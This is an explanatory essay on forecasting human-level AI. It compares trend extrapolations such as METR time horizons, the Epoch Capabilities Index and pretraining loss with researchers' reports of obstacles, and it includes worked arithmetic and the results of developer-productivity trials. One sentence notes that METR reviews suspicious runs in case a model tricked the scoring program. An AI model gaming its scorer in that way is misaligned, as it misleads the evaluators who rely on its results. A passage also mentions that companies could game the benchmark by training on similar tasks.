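# Forecasting human-level AI: broad trends against the obstacles researchers report

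## Two kinds of evidence about when human-level AI will arrive

Human-level AI is AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people can. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the twenty-second century. Some forecasters measure how fast AI has been improving and extrapolate from that trend. Others look at what AI systems still get wrong and doubt that the extrapolation is reliable.

Cotra and Lee had this disagreement over robots in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has long written about robotics. They were forecasting self-sufficient AI, a milestone well beyond human-level AI at which machines could run their own mines, factories and power plants if every human died. Cotra asked Lee to suppose that factories were building robots with bodies as good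 as human ones, and that output doubled every year, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. She suggested that one could then extend the doubling to the number required. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable once it has started, but he worried about repair. A robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out makes no money, and he saw no good way to predict when engineers would fix that. He had seen the same problem with self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it turned out to be very hard to guess when it would handle 99.99%. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee thought it as likely as not within 50.

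The same argument comes up about desk work. For *How close is AI to taking my job?*, an author at the research institute Epoch AI gave AI some tasks from their own job. One was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, got some of the article into Substack but struggled badly with the footnotes.

### What would count as human-level

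Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but people now use the term too loosely for forecasting, which needs a test that an AI system could fail. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model of September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it came years earlier, when machines began to have language. Other researchers in the same article think today's systems still don't qualify.

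In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 when AI would meet each of two tests of human-level ability. The first is met when machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, which they called full automation of labour, is met when the same holds for every occupation. Both tests exclude work where being human is essential, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern feasibility, not adoption. The two forecast dates were 69 years apart, though they ought to be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Different respondents appear to have answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any individual researcher was inconsistent. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suspect that the wording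 contributed to it.

Other forecasters compare AI with the best people in each field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI" for systems better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) equates this with automating all white-collar work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact test. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

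| Test | Whose forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Even odds by 2047 |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Even odds by 2116 |
| 90th-percentile professional, 90% of non-physical tasks | Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
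| Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

A single forecaster's dates also depend on the test used for human-level AI. Lee thought that AI could direct a whole society, with people wearing earpieces and cameras doing the physical work, a decade or longer before robots could replace those people cheaply. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median timeline. She defines three milestones for AI research. At "adequacy", AI could make some progress, however slowly, without any people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", research would speed up if the people left. She expected roughly three years between adequacy and supremacy,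 and a forecaster who says only "AI will automate AI research" could mean any of the three.

Some forecasts are about AI's use or effects rather than its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by staff, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects society. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

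Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The top-expert test looks harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet Lifland and colleagues' date is some twenty years earlier. The institute's conditions on price and commercial sale may explain a little of that gap, and its panel answered in April and May, before some of the evidence that led Lifland's group to change its forecast. For *AI Timelines*, a cleaner comparison, Habryka asked three forecasters in 2023 when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

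### Trends, obstacles and insiders

A trend argument extends a measured quantity at its past rate until it reaches a level that the forecaster equates with human-level AI. The quantity may be computing power, test scores or the length of task that AI can finish. METR found that this length was doubling about every seven months, according to *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). An obstacle report is a researcher's statement that current systems lack a particular ability and that the lack will delay human-level AI. The trouble with the footnotes is an observation, and it becomes an obstacle report only if a researcher also claims that failures of this kind will cause such a delay.

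Insiders are people whose work gives them first-hand knowledge of the systems or of the abilities in question. Employees of AI laboratories see models before release, but they also work for companies that want to sell them. Academic AI researchers know the methods and where they tend to fail. Cognitive scientists know the human side of the comparison, such as what it takes for a child to learn a word, though they may never have trained a model. Heavy professional users know their own jobs and notice when a draft that looks finished still needs work.

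In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) observes that industry insiders typically expect much faster progress than external observers do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI might be 2 to 3 years from surpassing almost all humans at almost everything, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it could take more than a century. We therefore can't assume that insiders focus on obstacles and outsiders on trends. Insiders also disagree with each other. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

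### The inside view and the outside view

The planning fallacy, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even when they know that similar projects ran late. For example, a student who plans a thesis chapter by chapter might estimate six months, even though most students in the department took a year. The student is taking the inside view, which means working from the details of the case at hand. Taking the outside view means asking how similar cases turned out, and it tends to predict thesis dates better because past completion times reflect problems that nobody planned for.

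Trend arguments draw on the inside view as well as the outside view, so they differ less sharply from obstacle reports than they seem to. In the dialogue that Habryka arranged, Erdil complained that Kokotajlo's forecast left very little room for Hofstadter's law, which says that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law doesn't apply to extending a trend. He said nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for the planning fallacy. He has a point about the slope, since a line through past years already includes past delays. But someone must also judge how high the line has to go before it means human-level AI, and that judgement can be too optimistic.

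The classification works even less well for actual models. Epoch AI's review of the main ones, from around 2022, put Cotra's projection of computing power under the inside view. Her model starts with guesses, based on the brain and evolution, about how much computation it would take to train a human-level system. These range from 10^24 to 10^52 operations. The model then factors in trends toward cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets, which gave a median date of 2052.

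Tom Davidson's model, which Epoch AI classed as an outside view, treats the research since about 1956 as a string of trials that have all failed so far, and ignores what AI systems can do. After s successes in n trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 65 failed years, that is 1/67, or about 1.5%, for the next year. The plain rule also gives a 50% chance to the first year of AI research, which is absurd, so Davidson used variants that start lower. His model gives an 11% chance by 2050, compared with 47% in Cotra's.

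Both camps also use the outside view when it supports their case. Lee's remark that things in robotics "always take longer than you think they will" supports the sceptic. The argument that "researchers are always reporting obstacles, and AI keeps getting past them" also takes the outside view, with old obstacle reports as the similar cases. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that AI experts had underestimated progress and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, had been even less accurate. Forecasters who compare AI to sidewalk delivery robots will predict a later date than those who rely on the record of recent AI forecasts, so the outside view is not much help until people agree on what AI is similar to.

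### What an obstacle report claims

A report of an obstacle to human-level AI combines three claims: that current systems lack an ability, that human-level AI requires it, and that the lack will last a long time. People can accept some of these and reject the rest. For example, two of Habryka's forecasters, Erdil and Cotra, agreed that AI systems were weak at transfer learning but disagreed about whether this mattered. Strong transfer learning would let a system trained on one genre of video game pick up another very quickly. Neither forecaster expected much improvement in the next few years. Erdil took this as one of his main reasons to think that AI would not greatly speed up the economy or its own development, while Cotra thought companies could get round the weakness by training AI directly to do AI research.

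It can be hard to tell whether an AI lacks an ability, because it may fail a test for some other reason. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of asking AI to follow up with a colleague about an earlier discussion, which goes badly because the AI doesn't know what was said. Access to the right messages might fix this without any new ability. Cotra and Lee could not settle whether humanoid robots do so little useful work because their hands are poor or because the AI controlling them is, and each problem would need a different fix.

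Whether human-level AI requires a particular ability depends partly on the definition. Clumsy robot hands would matter if the definition covers every task, but not if it covers only remote jobs. A machine may also be able to substitute another ability for the one it lacks. Some people give this answer to the argument that robots lack anything like human touch. They say that self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than the human eye, and that robot hands might use other sensors in the same way.

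The claim that AI will continue to lack an ability is a forecast, and knowing a failure well doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will be overcome. Grace and colleagues make this point about the researchers they surveyed, who are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Someone who has seen a real failure may also expect it to be overcome soon. The Epoch AI author whose footnotes were mangled gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do the whole task by the end of 2026, though very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

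Keeping the claims separate matters because the chance that all of them are true can be much lower than the chance that any one is. Suppose someone is 90% sure that an ability is missing, 70% sure that human-level AI requires it if it is missing, and 50% sure that, if both are true, it will stay missing for ten years. The chance that this obstacle causes a ten-year delay is then about 32%. But sceptics usually point to more than one obstacle. Three independent obstacles with the same odds would give about a 68% chance that at least one causes such a delay. Independence is doubtful, since a single advance in learning might remove several obstacles together.

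### The position in December 2026

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes how, by December 2026, AI could often complete very large programming jobs if success was easy to check. AI had also begun to speed up AI research. METR estimated that autumn that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But AI could not yet do that research alone. Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, thought that teams of agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks, though she wasn't sure. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since the 1990s, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another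 veteran of the field, objected that today's systems have to read the entire internet to get as far as they do. Factories were making thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots still had few uses.

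## The trend argument, premise by premise

The trend argument has three premises: a measured quantity has grown at a steady rate, it will keep growing at that rate, and the level it reaches by some date is enough for human-level AI. Anyone who accepts all three can calculate the date with simple arithmetic.

The premise about the level is the hardest to test, because a quantity can grow steadily and still be weak evidence about whether AI can do whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capability, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The premises about growth are easier to check, because there are records of three relevant quantities: the length of task AI can finish, its combined score on many tests, and how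 well it predicts text it hasn't seen.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it adopted in January 2026 had 228, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some, such as looking up a fact, take a person a few minutes, and 31 take eight hours or more. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

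METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that METR usually gets about four attempts per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get a usable time this way and relied on an expert's estimate.

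Each AI model gets the same instructions, plus tools such as a way to run code, and attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people also review suspicious runs, in case a model has tricked the scoring program. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A more capable model has a higher α, while β is how much the model's odds worsen each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂ t = α/β. At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/β doublings.

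Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists time horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR measured in May 2026. The two horizons are about 2.5 doublings apart, which makes β about 0.56. If the same curve holds for longer tasks, the model has a 14% chance of completing one that would take a person 167 hours, or about a month of work.

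Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer, and they vary a lot between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not how long an AI can keep working. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR also requires a long task to be one connected piece of work. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task because each repair reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

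### How fast the horizon has grown

The seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues, who tracked the 50% horizon of the best models from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year. The 80% horizon grew at a similar rate but was about five times shorter. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and said the trend might have sped up since 2024.

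The doubling time for AI time horizons has shortened. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, put recent growth at ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also gave 3.6 months. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remained weaker on work that called for judgement.

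The growth rate has roughly doubled since 2019, so the premise of steady growth is false if it means a single rate over that period. A forecaster can still defend the claim that growth has been at least exponential throughout, but must then choose which rate to extend. Over three years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 35, while a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies it by about 1,000.

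The speed-up came at about the time companies began to train "reasoning" models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best on verifiable tasks, where a program can quickly check the answer. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The faster rate may therefore overstate progress on tasks that aren't verifiable.

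### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way to check METR's trend is to use other people's tests. But AI models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, and a test hard enough for the newest models can't be used to compare the old ones, which all score zero. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. They gave each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumed that

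score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores best fit the real ones. The researchers can then compare two models that took different tests through other models that took both tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch's published index uses the same approach with different units.

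On the original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The fit used neither release dates nor computing power, so the method didn't force the scores onto a straight line. The same is true of METR's method, which uses release dates only when charting the results.

Ho and colleagues then compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found a close relationship (R² = 0.85):

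horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the index implied a doubling time of about four months when Ho and colleagues published it in 2025. A straight line on the index is therefore an exponential curve in the horizon. They extended the line for three years, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Their formula converts this to a horizon of roughly 1,900 hours, or nearly a working year, but the top of their 95% interval for the horizon was more than eleven times the bottom.

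The index supports METR's trend with a much wider set of tests, though many of these also have answers that are easy to check. It also combines different abilities into one number. Anthropic's Claude models exceeded the results predicted from their capability scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, but fell short of them on GeoBench, which involves images. A company that trains its models heavily for coding can therefore raise their index scores without improving them much elsewhere.

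Like the time horizon, the index has sped up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that its slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025 and then caught up. On this reading, each company sped up once, probably when it first used reinforcement learning on a large scale, so we shouldn't expect the slope to keep doubling every year or so. But METR, in its study inside Anthropic, attributed most of that company's acceleration to AI's help with research, which would make further speed-ups more likely.

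### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average penalty for bad predictions:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over N tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Lower is better. Researchers also call this number log-perplexity.

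In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

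There are ordinary explanations for the dramatic-looking break. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it would be a mistake. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

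Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that, measured by loss, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models became far more useful.

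The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the Epoch index and another capability measure, called MCI, did not. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesized in December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes. A forecaster who extended the loss record in 2024 would have missed the rise of reasoning models, and one who extends the steep part now would expect a jump in capability that the indices haven't yet shown. The loss record is good evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled, but a poor basis for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

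### From a growth rate to a date

The time horizon is better suited to setting a date, since its units are hours of human work. If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be H × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

This section uses Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours as the present horizon. It is the last point on METR's chart for the January 2026 tasks, and METR added it in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours and a working month about 167.

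| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.3 | 12 months, spring 2027 | 23 months, spring 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.8 | 25 months, spring 2028 | 48 months, spring 2030 |

A working year is twelve times as long as a working month, but reaching it takes only about 3.6 more doublings. This is why trend forecasters often seem relaxed about the exact threshold. At the faster rate, setting the threshold twelve times too low makes the forecast about 13 months too early.

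The same goes for errors in the starting value. If the horizon is really a tenth of what METR measured, or 1.74 hours, AI needs about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10) to reach each length in the table. That makes every date 12 months later at the faster rate and 23 months later at the slower one. If the true horizon is ten times longer than measured, the dates are earlier by the same amount, and AI would already have passed the working month in May 2026.

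Real uncertainties are easy to convert into months this way. Metavert gives an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours for Mythos Preview. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would need 6 to 15 months from the measurement to reach tasks that take a working month. A forecaster who wants AI to succeed 80% of the time would start from 3.1 hours, which adds 9 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a much bigger discrepancy. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart and the Epoch index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant error of that size would delay both the working month and the working year by about a year and a half at the faster rate. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far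 more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that is right, the doubling time is also wrong for real work, and the resulting error grows the further ahead one forecasts. Doubling the doubling time would double the wait for each date, adding about one year to the forecast for the working month and two to the forecast for the working year.

### Problems with the measurements

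The starting value is uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR normally ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that defeats some professionals is harder than the successful times suggest. It also found that a consistent error in the task times, as large as the differences between individual people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

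The growth rate changed much less, with the doubling time shifting by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense because an error that affects all models equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would seem too short, and newer models' horizons would be too low compared with older ones.

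Nguyen and Fithian found a problem with METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the past growth required relatively little improvement in the models. Above 30 minutes, however, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling, and the best models passed that point long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

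A more serious difficulty is that METR has been running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that in January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought this was much too low. METR had just estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the test's 19 software tasks that would take people more than 8 hours. When a model can do most of the hardest tasks, only a handful of failures are left to constrain the fitted curve. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and the 17.4 hours in the worked example is just above that.

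METR responded by adding longer tasks, but changing the test can change the measured growth rate. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026, Costa (2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the January 2026 collection. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That difference alone would shorten a measured doubling time from 7 months to 5.8. Seven models are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 31. The comparison still suggests that part of the speed-up METR reported in January came from the new tasks.

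Costa's audit also found that forecasters depend heavily on METR, whose time horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample. Those 52 results share the same tasks and curve-fitting method, so an error in the method could affect all of them. The sample was not a complete survey, but it suggests that citing dozens of points on METR's chart is closer to citing one source than dozens.

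People also object that METR chose tasks that a program can score, and that AI companies train their models on this kind of task. *How to game the METR plot* explains that a company could even produce training examples that closely resemble the test tasks, because the descriptions of most tasks between 1 minute and 16 hours are public. Kwa and colleagues themselves found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks with less structure.

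METR replies that it has looked at other fields and found similar exponential trends, though at very different levels. If that holds for most work, the choice of tasks mainly affects the starting value, and under the formula even a large error there means a delay of only a year or two. Cotra also pointed to jobs from outside the test that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, which AI agents had done imperfectly but better than most people expected. These jobs were also very well specified, so while they weaken the charge that companies trained for the test, they do little to show that AI is improving as fast at messy work.

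### Will the growth continue?

A trend can change even if it has been measured perfectly. METR fitted a straight line, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, to its data up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR didn't try to fit an S-shaped logistic curve over time because it had seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks just like an exponential, and small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule one out.

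The forecast changes noticeably if the doubling time changes even modestly with each doubling. With the same starting point of 17.4 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, AI reaches the working year after about 33 months instead of 25 if each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. If each takes 10% less time, AI gets there in 18 or 19 months. The doubling time fell by about half between 2019 and 2026, which is some evidence that it is shortening progressively, but a single speed-up from reinforcement learning would produce much the same pattern in so few years of data.

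Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the shape of the curve may not mean anything. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming, but no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Growth that is linear on the Epoch index is exponential in METR's hours, and neither scale is the true one. Lewis is right that this undermines statements such as "AI is improving exponentially". But a dated forecast only needs the horizon in hours to keep doubling at a similar pace, even if going from 1 hour to 2 is not the same amount of improvement as going from 100 to 200. The forecaster still has to bet that progress, which has looked regular on this scale, will continue to look regular for tasks far longer than any METR has tested. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that irregularities exist.

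Sceptics have misjudged the trend too. One LessWrong writer who criticised people's reactions to METR's paper in 2025 later noted that the critique looked wrong.

The most concrete reason to expect a slowdown is that computing power can't keep growing so fast. *METR Time Horizons* attributes a good part of the recent pace to reinforcement learning, on which companies at first spent only a small part of their computing budgets. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of the computing power for a new model and its share grew tenfold each year, it would use all of that power after two years. From then on, it could grow only as fast as the total budget. The post therefore forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no sign of this yet, but an estimate fitted to several years of models would be slow to reveal a recent change.

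Better methods could make up for slower growth in computing power by getting more out of each chip. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes regards such efficiency gains as a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Outsiders can't easily check how much of the growth in the horizon came from more computing power and how much from better methods. Costa found only seven systems with both a public estimate of their training compute and a METR horizon, and none of the closed models from 2026 in his sample had a compute estimate. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore assumes that whatever has driven it will continue.

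## From measured tasks to whole jobs

Even if AI keeps improving on tests at its present rate, a trend forecaster has to assume that some level of performance on those tests means it can do human work. A METR task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result, but most jobs have neither.

Suppose a hospital asks a programmer to fix its appointment system because the staff find it slow. Nobody has said what "slow" means, and the receptionists are actually complaining about how many screens they have to click through, which measuring loading times would not reveal. The programmer remembers that a colleague removed one of those screens two years ago and broke the billing. The head of billing has to agree to any change and is still annoyed about the last one. Nobody can score the new version when it goes live, because even if missed appointments fall a little over the next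 year, a mild flu season could have the same effect.

The programming in this job might take two days, and AI could probably do it. But success on two-day programming tasks is weak evidence about whether AI could do the rest of the job. Longer test tasks don't necessarily give better evidence, because a task can take a month and still have completely clear instructions. The rest of the job also limits how much AI can help. If AI makes half of a job three times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole job goes only 1.5 times as fast.

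### METR's trial of experienced developers

A more direct test is to time real work done with AI. Many earlier experiments used set exercises instead. For example, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) timed 96 Google engineers on an assigned task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR instead studied 16 open-source developers working on their own projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip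 decided whether they could use AI on it. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because AI can lead people to write longer code or split one piece of work into several, which looks like higher productivity in studies that count lines or submissions. When the developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

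The researchers estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. S came out at +19%, so AI made the work slower. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers came away thinking it had taken 80. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

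The developers misjudged what AI contributed, but they were otherwise fairly good at judging their work. They knew which tasks were big, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well, and they said it didn't use their unwritten knowledge of the projects. Self-contained test tasks leave out this kind of context. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as speculative, because they examined 21 possible causes with too little data to test each one properly. They also thought AI might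 well speed up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

### Why METR's follow-up was harder to interpret

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) published the results:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
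|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original group, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates show time saved, but their intervals include zero. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much more.

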